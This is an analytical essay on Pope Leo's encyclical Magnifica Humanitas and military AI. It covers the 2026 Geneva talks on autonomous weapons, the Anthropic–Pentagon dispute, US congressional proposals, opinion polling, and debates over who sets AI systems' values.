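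Pacifists also fear that precision will make war respectable. Leo permits self-defence, but he similarly warns that AI will accustom people to the idea that violence is inevitable and "needs only to be optimized". Pax Christi USA (2026), part of the Catholic peace movement, welcomed paragraph 192, saying it had "moved the needle" in a decades-long debate.

Pacifists can accept this argument and still care how wars are fought. Some Quaker bodies belong to Stop Killer Robots, and they can consistently seek limits on weapons while opposing every use of them. But they then have to admit that a war with fewer civilian deaths is less bad than one with more. If supervised software reduced those deaths, a pacifist would have a reason to prefer it, while still opposing the war.

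Critics of pacifism ask who will protect the people an aggressor attacks. Pacifists often answer with civil resistance, such as strikes and mass refusal to cooperate. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, 2011) examined campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that nonviolent ones succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. This partly supports Leo's claim that humanity has more effective tools than force. But the campaigns mostly opposed governments or occupiers who were already in control, so the figures don't show that civil resistance could stop an invasion or a missile attack.

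### The duty to defend

The Catechism describes legitimate defence as both a right and a grave duty for those responsible for other people's lives. A Christian may choose to turn the other cheek, but a president who does so puts other people at risk. In Jewish law, the twelfth-century jurist Maimonides similarly counted a war to save Israel from an attacker among the wars that God commands. Some believers infer that a state must not leave its people without a defence that its enemy has.

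An enemy's possession of a weapon does not make it right to use the same one. States that have renounced poison gas may not answer a gas attack with gas, but they must still provide masks and shelters and find other means of fighting back. A government has a duty to protect people by permissible means, so if it gives up autonomous weapons, it must look for another way to meet the threat.

Clergy on both sides of the war in Ukraine have defended their armies. In March 2024, after Francis spoke of the courage of the "white flag", the leaders of the Ukrainian Greek Catholic Church said that Ukrainians could not surrender because surrender meant death. Ukrainian priests have also blessed drones that volunteers bought for soldiers. People pilot most of these drones, so blessing them does not mean approving weapons that choose their own targets.

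Patriarch Kirill went further in September 2022, when he preached that a Russian soldier who dies doing his duty washes away all his sins. In March 2024 the World Russian People's Council, which he heads, called the invasion a "holy war". In October 2026 Leo said that there is no such thing and that "only peace is holy", a remark Mathis quotes. The Russian Church's own social teaching, adopted in 2000, lists conditions for a just war that closely resemble the Catholic ones, including exhausting peaceful means and protecting civilians. Kirill supported the invasion despite those conditions, which is the kind of failure McElroy had in mind when he called the criteria elastic.

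Russian priests have blessed missiles too, but in 2020 a Church commission's draft proposed ending the blessing of weapons that can kill an indefinite number of people, including indiscriminate ones. The commission was thinking mainly of nuclear missiles. The draft did not mention autonomy, but its reasoning might also cover a swarm of drones whose users cannot know whom it will kill.

Rabbis have debated the software itself more directly. Shlomo Brody opposes autonomous weapons even though he recognises a special duty to protect one's own people, whereas the Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham sees little reason to fear them.

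The war in Ukraine also shows how Leo's rule would disadvantage a country under attack. Russian jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so Ukrainian engineers have written software that keeps the drone on course for a vehicle the pilot has already chosen. Leo's rule appears to allow this, because a person decided to strike that vehicle. It also appears to allow automated guns to shoot down incoming drones. But each counter-attack on the crews who launch those drones would have to wait for a person to decide, even if the enemy's machines attack without waiting.

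## How have governments responded?

A country that makes its officers decide on every strike is at less of a disadvantage if its enemies must do the same. This gives popes a practical reason to ask for a treaty as well as good conduct. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave their fullest answer so far at their seventh review conference, in Geneva in November 2026. At these conferences, held about every five years, they decide what the convention should do next.

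### The appeal of August 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), issued a joint statement on 25 August, ahead of the November conference. Keaten (2026), in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, quotes their warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning machines that target people autonomously. They had made a similar appeal in 2023 and thought the risks had grown since. They told governments that the conference offered "the clearest path available" to binding rules.

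Guterres and Spoljaric asked states to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others, rather than ban them all. Keaten writes that neither the UN nor the Red Cross had confirmed the use of such weapons in battle. This presumably refers to weapons that target people, since the Red Cross says armies already use autonomous defences against missiles.

The Red Cross also wanted states to draft the rules within a year. Pope Leo backed that call, according to NPR's Imogen Foulkes in *Killer robots* (2026).

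### What the Holy See asked for in November

The Holy See submitted a working paper dated 19 November to the conference. Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026) shows that the Holy See's diplomats took their standard of human control word for word from the encyclical. They asked for a legally binding agreement and a moratorium until states concluded one.

According to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026), the Holy See also argued that the law of war's rules on sparing civilians and on proportionate harm both call for "unique and irreplaceable" human virtues. This is a shrewd reply to governments that consider existing law sufficient, because on this view existing law already requires a human being. A military lawyer would usually answer that the commander can exercise her judgement before launch.

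The Holy See also made an argument that does not depend on theology. It warned that the algorithms of opposing forces could interact in unforeseen ways and escalate a conflict out of control. For example, if two countries patrolled a border with drones that return fire automatically, and one drone mistook a flare for a shot, both fleets could be fighting before an officer on either side had looked at a screen. Even governments that care little about the dignity of enemy soldiers have reason to fear being drawn into a war this way.

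The Holy See's permanent ban would be narrower than the one Leo had requested three weeks earlier. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes a proposal for a moratorium on all lethal autonomous weapons, but a "clear and specific prohibition" only on those that target human beings or can be expected to cause accidental human casualties. States would regulate the rest, InfoVaticana reports. The ban might not cover a munition that targets tanks in open country, because its target is a vehicle and the deaths of the crew are not accidental. If civilians live nearby, the clause on accidental casualties would probably apply.

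The encyclical forbids anyone to delegate lethal force, whatever the weapon's target. The diplomats may have asked for the minimum they thought other states could accept. They also revived a 2021 Vatican proposal for an international organisation to oversee AI development. It would be one of the institutions that Leo said in October the world lacks.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. According to Jurist, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding text. Because decisions required consensus, this majority could not overrule states that objected.

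Russia delayed the opening day by objecting to the agenda. Its delegates argued that the law of war already governs autonomous weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms and, Foulkes reports, proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* also names Israel among the opponents.

Other governments' positions are less clear. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, lists China, Iran, Ukraine and European and NATO states as supporting a new protocol or willing to consider one. It also lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as resisting a new binding law. A government can be willing to discuss a protocol while hoping it ends up voluntary, so the count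 of 98 probably overstates how many would have signed a strict treaty. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering, while the American delegates were at least looking for a text everyone could accept. The Americans also said that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons that week.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the drafts through the week. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the outcome matches those of the news agencies.

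| Time | What the draft told states to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
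| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The wording of the last line makes several concessions. It uses "elaborate", which can apply to almost any document, rather than "negotiate", the usual word for treaties. An "instrument" may be a treaty or a non-binding declaration, and working "by consensus" leaves every party with a veto. According to Løvold, Russia objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its chief delegate reportedly said Moscow had not authorised negotiations of any kind.

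The CCW's expert group will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether to make it binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that people might see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, also defended the result. The Red Cross said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding text.

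Nakamitsu has a point, because states had been discussing the subject since 2014 without agreeing to write anything, and now they have agreed to draft a text. But the states that most wanted freedom to develop these weapons kept their veto over the text's content and legal force.

### What this leaves of the pope's request

Leo had asked for concrete steps towards a ban. The states agreed on a step, but it does not have to lead to a ban. They did not adopt the moratorium, so in January 2027 an army could order drones that find and attack people by themselves, and use them throughout the two years of drafting, without violating the new decision.

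The army would still have to obey the existing law of war, so Foulkes slightly overstates the problem when she writes that such weapons will "remain unregulated". Georgia Hinds, the Red Cross lawyer she interviewed, said that the commander stays accountable. The law still lacks a rule against the weapon itself, which would apply before anyone had misused it.

A binding protocol in 2028 would be closer to what Leo wants, but a CCW protocol binds only the parties that separately accept it, so Russia could let one pass and then not accept it. As a party to the convention, the Holy See could also have blocked November's text. Like the seven sponsors, it evidently let the text pass, presumably because an objection would have left them all with no mandate.

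Supporters of a ban could negotiate outside the CCW, and Løvold thinks they will now have to. States did this with landmines in 1997 and with cluster munitions in 2008, after the CCW had failed to ban them. The Holy See helped organise the cluster munitions talks as part of a small group of states that included Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand. Those four all sponsored the proposal in Geneva. Without a consensus rule, such a group could write the ban the Holy See asked for.

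But the main military powers would probably not join such a treaty. The United States and Russia have joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty. Campaigners reply that a treaty can put pressure even on countries that stay out, by making manufacturers and allies reluctant to be associated with a banned weapon. The landmine treaty offers some support for this, since many countries that didn't join stopped exporting landmines. But landmines were cheap and rich armies could do without them, whereas the main military powers expect autonomy to matter a great deal in their next war.

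### The Pentagon, Anthropic and the courts

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the American armed forces a memo on his AI Acceleration Strategy. He wrote that they must "more fully incorporate AI and Autonomy" into planning, tactics and experiments, according to Crux. He also wanted companies selling AI to the Pentagon to accept any lawful use of it. *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* (2026) reports that by late April he was promoting an autonomous warfare command to Congress.

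Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute sharpened after the Pentagon used AI in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work.

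Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts because the Pentagon had issued them under different laws. In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

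Catholic scholars sided with the company on the moral question, arguing in The Washington Post's *To Catholic thinkers, Pentagon's AI demands violate 'human dignity'* (2026) that nobody can ethically hand decisions about life and death to machines. It is unclear whether any church or other religious body filed its own brief. A brief on human dignity would have had little bearing on the result, because the judges had to decide whether the government had punished speech and whether a supplier posed a risk, and neither question depended on whether a machine may kill.

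### Twenty religious leaders write to Congress

The dispute prompted the religious leaders' letter of April 2026. Its 20 signatories wrote to the senior Republican and Democrat on each of the House and Senate armed services committees. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, published the text. The signatories urged Congress to set legal limits on "when and how" the Pentagon may deploy AI-powered autonomous weapons, so that members of the armed forces always make the final decision to take a life. They appealed to human dignity and also argued, on practical grounds, that today's AI is not ready for such decisions.

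They objected in particular to leaving the matter to the Pentagon's own directive, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". Axios quotes their complaint that this standard is "ill-defined" and that the defense secretary can change it at any time without asking Congress. Both criticisms are accurate, and the second proved timely. Trump's memorandum of 5 June ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive and to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

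Congress responded with several proposals, most of them attached to the annual defence bill. Senator Jack Reed, who had received the letter as his committee's senior Democrat, helped write language that the committee's June draft largely followed. The Arms Control Association notes that the same draft largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology. Senator Mark Kelly added an amendment that would make the 2023 directive law. On 8 June, Senator Adam Schiff introduced a separate bill on the design and safety of these weapons, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026).

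In the House, Michigan Republican Tom Barrett offered an amendment on 16 June, published as the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). A month later, he and two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, sponsored the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, which exempts missile defence. The House Armed Services Committee took up decision-support systems. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, calls this a "big change".

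These proposals fall far short of the standard in the letter, because they would allow an officer to launch a munition after careful thought and then let it choose what to attack.

| Text | Standard | Would it stop the munition? |
|---|---|---|
| Religious leaders' letter, April | Service members always make the final decision to take a life | Yes |
| Senate committee's draft, June | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility" | No |
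| Kelly's amendment, June | The 2023 directive, made law | No; the directive permits such weapons |
| Barrett's amendment, June | No offensive lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Probably not |
| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, July | Meaningful human oversight, or a human decision-maker in the loop | Unclear; watching the munition might count as oversight |
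| House committee's draft | The directive would also cover mission planning | No, but it would reach software that recommends targets |

Small Wars Journal says Kelly's amendment would block the removal of people from the steps that lead to a strike, but this overstates what the directive contains. The amendment would resolve the religious leaders' second complaint, because a defense secretary could no longer rewrite the rule alone, but it would leave the "ill-defined" standard unchanged. None of the proposals appears to have become law by early December.

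### The administration and the encyclical

The White House does not seem to have replied formally to the passages on weapons in *Magnifica Humanitas*. On the day Leo presented the encyclical, The National reported that he had already angered Trump by criticising the war in Iran. Leo had asked for politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". Trump's memorandum on removing barriers followed 11 days later. Nothing suggests it was a reply, and the Pentagon had been moving in that direction since January.

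Vice President JD Vance came closest to agreeing with the pope, calling for life-and-death decisions to stay in human hands. In June, a group of security and AI specialists cited these recent calls in a letter to the armed services committees, which Americans for Responsible Innovation also published. Vance had already clashed with Leo over just war, so he may well have had the encyclical in mind, but officers, engineers and Pentagon spokesmen use much the same phrase. His call did not stop the administration from opposing a binding treaty in November.

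### The G7 and other governments

Francis addressed the G7 summit in June 2024. In their communiqué, the G7 leaders recognised the need for a framework for the responsible military use of AI. They encouraged more states to join an American-led political declaration on the subject, which is voluntary and bans no weapon. Officials settle most of such a communiqué before the leaders arrive, so his speech could hardly have changed it. Two years later, five of the seven members (Britain, France, Germany, Japan and the United States) were still resisting a binding law.

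Italy's government has cited a religious text on AI more openly than most governments. When Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni announced in April 2024 that Francis would attend the summit, she praised the Rome Call and its "algorethics", meaning ethics built into algorithms. But the Rome Call contains no rule on weapons, and Italy was not among the seven states that led the push for a treaty in 2026.

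Pakistan called for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2013, several months before the Holy See first raised the subject at the CCW, and Egypt called for one in 2014. Both calls came before the Riyadh Charter of 2025, so the charter cannot explain why some Muslim-majority states oppose these weapons.

### What influence can be shown?

Governments sometimes credit a pope with influencing their decisions. When the United States and Cuba restored relations in December 2014, Barack Obama and Raúl Castro both thanked Francis, who had written to them and whose officials had hosted their negotiators. No government seems to have given a pope similar credit on autonomous weapons. Reporters named Leo among those who wanted action in Geneva, which shows that his views were heard but not that any delegation changed its instructions.

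Beyer's statement in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026) begins "No machine should ever be given the power to decide to kill", which is very similar to Francis's line at the G7. The echo may be deliberate, but it is weaker evidence of religious influence than it may seem, because Guterres had been calling machines with the power to take lives "morally repugnant" since 2018. The mention of the religious leaders' letter came from Axios, in its report on the bill.

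Leo's word "disarm" is easier to trace because few people applied it to AI before him. ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), published on the Red Cross's blog in August, makes "a humanitarian case for disarming AI". The word probably came from the encyclical. By November, the CCW's mandate did not include the word, and the Red Cross had wanted binding rules for five years.

The Vatican has often followed others on this issue. Guterres proposed his 2026 deadline in 2023, and the Holy See endorsed it the next year. Religious groups adopted the division between banned and regulated weapons from the Red Cross. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding instrument in 2018, before any pope had addressed world leaders on the subject. Religious support can still strengthen a proposal that began elsewhere.

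In the UN General Assembly, where the Holy See has no vote, 152 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, and 166 supported another a year later, after Pope Francis had spoken to the G7. The increase reflects attendance more than persuasion, because support in the earlier committee votes fell from 164 to 161. The United States voted in favour in both years but against in 2025, after Trump had returned to office.

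Religious influence seems plausible because Catholicism is the largest religious tradition in six of the seven countries that led the push for a treaty in 2026, all except New Zealand. But it is also the largest in France and Italy, which were not among the seven. Four of the seven, Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico, had also led the effort for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, so their history of working for humanitarian disarmament explains their role at least as well as a shared religion does.

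Congress, too, had its own reasons to restrain the Pentagon. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, describes lawmakers who used the defence bill to do so because they were frustrated by the war in Iran and the dismissal of senior officers. The 20 religious leaders gave them a moral argument at a convenient moment. Their letter probably did not decide the wording, since the drafts kept the one phrase it attacked.

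The case for religious influence is strongest for setting the agenda, rather than for any later decision. PAX, a Dutch group with church roots, helped found the campaign that brought autonomous weapons to the CCW. It contributed staff, contacts and years of work, though its secular partners might have managed without it.

Religious arguments may also influence governments privately. A minister may hear an argument at Mass and give her cabinet a legal reason for the same conclusion, and delegates' instructions are mostly secret. Researchers could look for this influence by comparing governments' positions before and after May 2026. If the encyclical had an effect, states with many Catholics should have shifted towards a treaty more than similar states with few. Nobody seems to have made that comparison yet. The seven sponsors would add little to it, because they favoured binding rules before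 Leo became pope.

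## How have the public and AI companies responded?

Nobody has made this before-and-after comparison for governments, but researchers interviewed the same group of Americans in early 2026 and again after Leo presented *Magnifica Humanitas*. Their results and other polls suggest that many Americans already agreed with parts of what Leo says about AI. There is little sign so far that he changed people's minds.

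### How many people have heard of the encyclical?

No pollster seems to have asked people whether they had heard of *Magnifica Humanitas*, though some have asked about Leo himself. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 9,750 American adults from 26 May to 1 June, starting the day after the presentation, and found that 19% had never heard of him, down from 27% the previous summer. *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (Smith, 2026) reports that even among the 1,848 Catholics in the sample, 9% had never heard of him. Probably far fewer people have heard of the encyclical than of the pope. A survey by CARA, a Catholic research centre, found that most American Catholics were unaware of *Laudato si'*, Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment, according to the Catholic Review.

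The encyclical got a lot of attention online. Leo's post about it on X passed 21 million views within days, according to New Lines Magazine. *The Pope quoted Gandalf, called AI a Tower of Babel* (Fauria, 2026), an Associated Press story, reported on young atheists who admire the encyclical. But a view means only that the post appeared on a screen, and atheist admirers are newsworthy partly because they are unusual.

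### Agreement without the pope's name

The most useful poll on the encyclical's content is YouGov's *More expect AI to affect the economy negatively than positively* (2026). Between 29 May and 1 June, YouGov asked 1,604 adult citizens about five statements on AI. It adapted two from Leo and three from well-known figures in AI, but did not tell respondents who had made them. The percentages come from YouGov's full published results (2026).

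| Statement, shortened | Origin | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has no feelings and cannot know from experience what love, friendship or responsibility are | Leo | 83% | 7% |
| People can embrace AI to relieve suffering if they keep their capacity for relationship and love | Leo | 61% | 22% |
| AI will make possible things nobody can yet imagine | Sundar Pichai, Google | 65% | 21% |
| AI will change jobs much as earlier tools did | Sam Altman, OpenAI | 54% | 30% |
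| If anybody builds a superintelligence, everyone will die | Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI researcher | 22% | 50% |

People who liked Leo and people who disliked him agreed with his statements at similar rates. YouGov reasonably concluded that his ideas about AI are less polarising than other aspects of his papacy. But the poll doesn't show that he persuaded anyone, because respondents did not know the statements came from a pope. Scanlon (2026), in *Poll*, missed this distinction when she reported for the Catholic agency OSV News that 83% "agreed with the pontiff's statement". She also quoted the encyclical's longer sentence, which says that AI has no body and does not mature through relationships, although respondents never saw those claims.

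Neither of Leo's statements is about weapons or who should make a decision. Someone could accept that software feels nothing and still want it to aim missiles because it would not panic. Another question in the same YouGov poll is closer to his argument. Asked "Do you trust AI to make ethical decisions?", 75% said no and 7% said yes. But many of the 75% may have said no because they expect AI to make mistakes, whereas Leo would object even if it made none.

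Jason Husser, director of the Elon University Poll in North Carolina, said that parts of the encyclical resonate with "many, but far from all" American adults, according to the Weirton Daily Times' *Pope's AI warnings match Americans' responses* (2026). His examples came from an April survey of North Carolinians, taken before Leo published the encyclical.

### The same people, before and after

*Artificial Intelligence* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, University of Pennsylvania, 2026) reports surveys of American adults in February and March and again in June and July. The researchers interviewed 1,241 people both times. The last column of the table shows how much those people's answers changed, with the 95% confidence interval.

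| Opinion | Feb.–March | June–July | Change among the same people, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% | +3.4 (−0.3 to +7.1) |
| AI's effect on the country will be negative | 42% | 39% | −1.4 (−5.1 to +2.3) |
| Opposed to new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% | +12.5 (+9.0 to +16.1) |

Public support for regulation, which Leo strongly favours, may have risen slightly, but the change is small enough to be chance. Opposition to data centres clearly grew, by 15 points among Republicans and 12 among Democrats. Leo warns about the environmental harm data centres cause, but he is unlikely to be the main reason for the rise, because it was larger among Republicans, and Catholic Republicans had been growing less favourable towards him. The survey had no question about the pope, so it cannot separate people who had heard of the encyclical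 from those who had not. If Leo persuaded a few per cent of Americans, the effect could easily be too small for a survey of this size to detect.

Concern about AI was also widespread before May. In February, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). YouGov put the share at 71% in early May and 65% just after the encyclical, though it worded the two questions slightly differently.

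### What happened after the climate encyclical

*Laudato si'* is the best-measured precedent. Nan Li and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?*, used telephone interviews with about 2,750 American adults, including more than 700 Catholics. About half were interviewed shortly before Pope Francis published the encyclical in June 2015 and the rest afterwards. They found no general increase in concern about climate change. Opinion was more polarised among people who had heard of the encyclical, with liberals more concerned and conservatives less so. Conservative Catholics who knew about it also rated the pope as less credible on climate change than those who did not know about it.

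In 2015, conservative Catholics faced a disagreement between their pope and their party over climate change, and one way to resolve it was to decide that popes know little about the subject. The study can't prove that the encyclical led them to this view, because people who follow the news closely are both more partisan and more likely to hear about an encyclical.

Other researchers found signs that Francis had more influence. *The Francis Effect* (Maibach and colleagues, 2015) compared surveys from the spring and autumn of 2015. The share of Catholics who thought global warming was happening rose by about ten points, and 35% of Catholics said the pope's position had influenced their views. But people are poor judges of what changed their minds, and Francis had also toured the United States that September. Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues (2017) showed randomly chosen participants a photograph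 of Francis before asking them about the climate. These participants were somewhat more likely than the others to call climate change a moral issue. The random selection makes this better evidence of cause and effect, but the researchers measured the effect only minutes later.

The parties disagree much less about AI than they did about the climate. In the YouGov poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. Views of Leo himself have become more partisan, however. Smith reports that between August 2025 and June 2026, the share with an unfavourable view of him rose from 6% to 22% among Catholic Republicans and from 2% to 5% among Catholic Democrats. His public quarrel with President Trump over the war in Iran took place between the two surveys and probably explains more of the change than the encyclical does.

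Polling on the Iran war also shows that Republicans can agree with a pope's statements but still side with a president against him. In April, YouGov (2026) found that more Republicans agreed than disagreed with each of several statements Pope Leo had made about the war. When asked whose side they were on, however, 66% of Republicans chose Trump and Vice President JD Vance, and 10% chose Leo. Fewer than half of Catholics (42%) sided with the pope, while 31% sided with Trump and Vance. If Republicans came to see limits on military AI as something the pope supports and Trump opposes, most might well side with Trump again.

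Pollsters could measure Leo's influence directly with an experiment that shows half the respondents his rule against delegating lethal force under his name and the other half the same rule without a name, then compares their responses. His influence could be positive among Democrats and negative among Republicans. No published study seems to have run this kind of experiment on a religious statement about AI.

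In the most closely related research, *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright (2023) found that people prompted to think about God were more willing to accept an AI system's recommendation over a person's. This result is awkward for Leo. They suggest that thinking about God reminds people how small and fallible humans are. However, the participants heard no religious teaching about AI, so a sermon on the encyclical could have the opposite effect.

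### Polls on weapons and automated decisions

Good international polling on autonomous weapons is several years old. In a December 2020 poll commissioned by Stop Killer Robots, Ipsos asked nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, explaining that these differ from drones whose targets people choose. Of those polled, 62% opposed using such weapons in war and 21% supported it. About two-thirds of the opponents said that allowing machines to kill would cross a moral line. That is close to the religious argument, though respondents picked the reason from a list.

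This opposition may not be firm. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Michael Horowitz (2016) varied the circumstances described to Americans and found that they were considerably more supportive when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing the weapons. Governments usually make that argument, so a poll that leaves it out probably overstates how much opposition would remain after a public debate.

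In Pew's 2018 survey of 4,594 American adults, 56% considered it unacceptable to use an automated risk score in parole decisions, and 68% said the same of a personal finance score built from many kinds of consumer data. In a larger Pew survey published in 2023, 71% opposed letting AI make the final decision to hire someone, but only 41% opposed letting it review applications. Most people apparently distinguish, as the religious texts do, between software that helps people decide and software that makes the decision. This distinction is less clear than it sounds, since software that draws up a shortlist also rejects everyone it leaves off.

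### An AI executive at the Vatican

Leo broke with custom by presiding over the presentation of his own encyclical on 25 May. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, was one of the most anticipated speakers, according to Catholic News Service. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had made the company popular with some Catholic ethicists. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026), Olah's invitation drew criticism before the event from people who thought the Vatican was tacitly endorsing a large technology company.

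Paolo Carozza, a law professor at the University of Notre Dame, told the newspaper that the arrangement made him nervous. He had "no doubt" that the leading AI companies would love to use religious communities to give their work an "ethical imprimatur". Carozza has firsthand experience of this difficulty because he chairs the Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds to review its content decisions. The Rev. Andrea Ciucci of the Pontifical Academy for Life replied that those who create the technology must also bear responsibility for it, "so we need to talk to them".

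Ciucci's answer justifies talking to companies, but it does not explain why one of them should appear on stage. Leo could have questioned Olah just as closely in a private meeting, without giving Anthropic publicity that its competitors did not get. One advantage of a public appearance is that it puts an executive on record beside a text that criticises his industry. The encyclical does not flatter Anthropic, since it argues for regulation and against concentrating computing power in private hands.

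However, it may have influenced the wording. The Inquirer notes that Leo explains the unpredictability of AI by saying that programmers build a framework on which it "grows", which is also how Anthropic describes its models. Other researchers use the same image, and it describes training reasonably well. But it can be convenient for a company, because people blame a maker less for flaws in something grown than in something built. Leo still insists that developers are responsible at every stage.

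The Church and the AI industry were in contact long before the encyclical. Executives from Google and LinkedIn have taken part in the Minerva Dialogues, which began nearly a decade ago, and Microsoft and IBM signed the Rome Call in 2020. Representatives of companies including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Palantir attended a June 2025 conference in Rome on AI, ethics and corporate governance, and Leo sent the conference a message. Anthropic has also asked religious leaders, including Catholics, for advice on how its AI should behave.

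According to the Inquirer, the companies in these meetings want the Church's approval while they face public anger over lost jobs and misinformation, and the Church hopes to recover moral authority after its sexual abuse scandals. Whether the meetings are more than moral cover depends on what the companies do afterwards, such as whether they refuse a profitable contract on the advice of a rabbi or bishop. If the advisers may not publish their disagreements, a company can advertise the consultation and ignore what they said.

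### Whose values?

AI companies use "alignment" to mean making a system act on the values its developers intend. In paragraphs 106, 107 and 111 of the encyclical, Leo argues that aligning AI with human values is not enough if a few people choose those values. Elsewhere, he warns that "small but highly influential groups" can shape information, democratic processes and the economy to their own advantage.

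Better alignment makes Leo's problem more serious. Suppose 200 million people ask the same chatbot for advice, and some of them want to know whether to move an ailing parent into a nursing home. The company must decide how much the chatbot should stress duty to parents, the adult child's own life or the cost. Perfect alignment would prevent the erratic answers that failed alignment produces, but it would also mean that a few dozen employees had given the same moral advice to millions of families who never chose them.

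An engineer could fairly reply that somebody has to choose a model's values, since a model with none would help a poisoner as readily as a cook. Putting the values to a vote might not satisfy Leo either, because the Catholic Church does not think majorities determine right and wrong. His argument is more persuasive as one about power, because choosing even good values gives people great influence over others, who should have some way to object. The encyclical also relies on subsidiarity, one of the principles listed in the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's summary of *Magnifica Humanitas*. Subsidiarity means that larger institutions should not take over decisions that families and local communities can make themselves. A chatbot that helped the family work out its own priorities would respect that principle better than one that recommended the nursing home.

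Part of this argument appeals to conservatives who disagree with Leo about much else. A column published by Rasmussen Reports, *Pope Leo Needs Trump to Tame AI*, calls the pope "absolutely correct" about transparency and argues that ordinary people should know who teaches the machines and by what rules. This is less than Leo asks for, since a company could publish every rule and the name of everyone who wrote it and still give the public no say in the next version.

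### The executives' dispute of November 2026

In November, AI executives argued publicly over whether people should ever hand decision-making power to a superintelligent system. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

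Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Altman and Wang agree with Leo that people must decide, but they do not say which people. If three chief executives set the rules for every widely used model, humans would be in charge, but Leo's objection in paragraph 107 would still apply. Amodei's appeal to democratic processes comes closer to answering that objection, though he too runs a company that chooses its models' values. All three men also compete for customers, which gives each a commercial reason to appear more responsible than the others.

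Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is harder to reconcile with the encyclical. Leo forbids people to entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to machines, however narrow the task. Even a narrow task can involve such a decision, as when a machine destroys a particular rocket launcher or decides whether to release a particular prisoner. Amodei evidently does not think every task suits AI either, since his company tried to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons.
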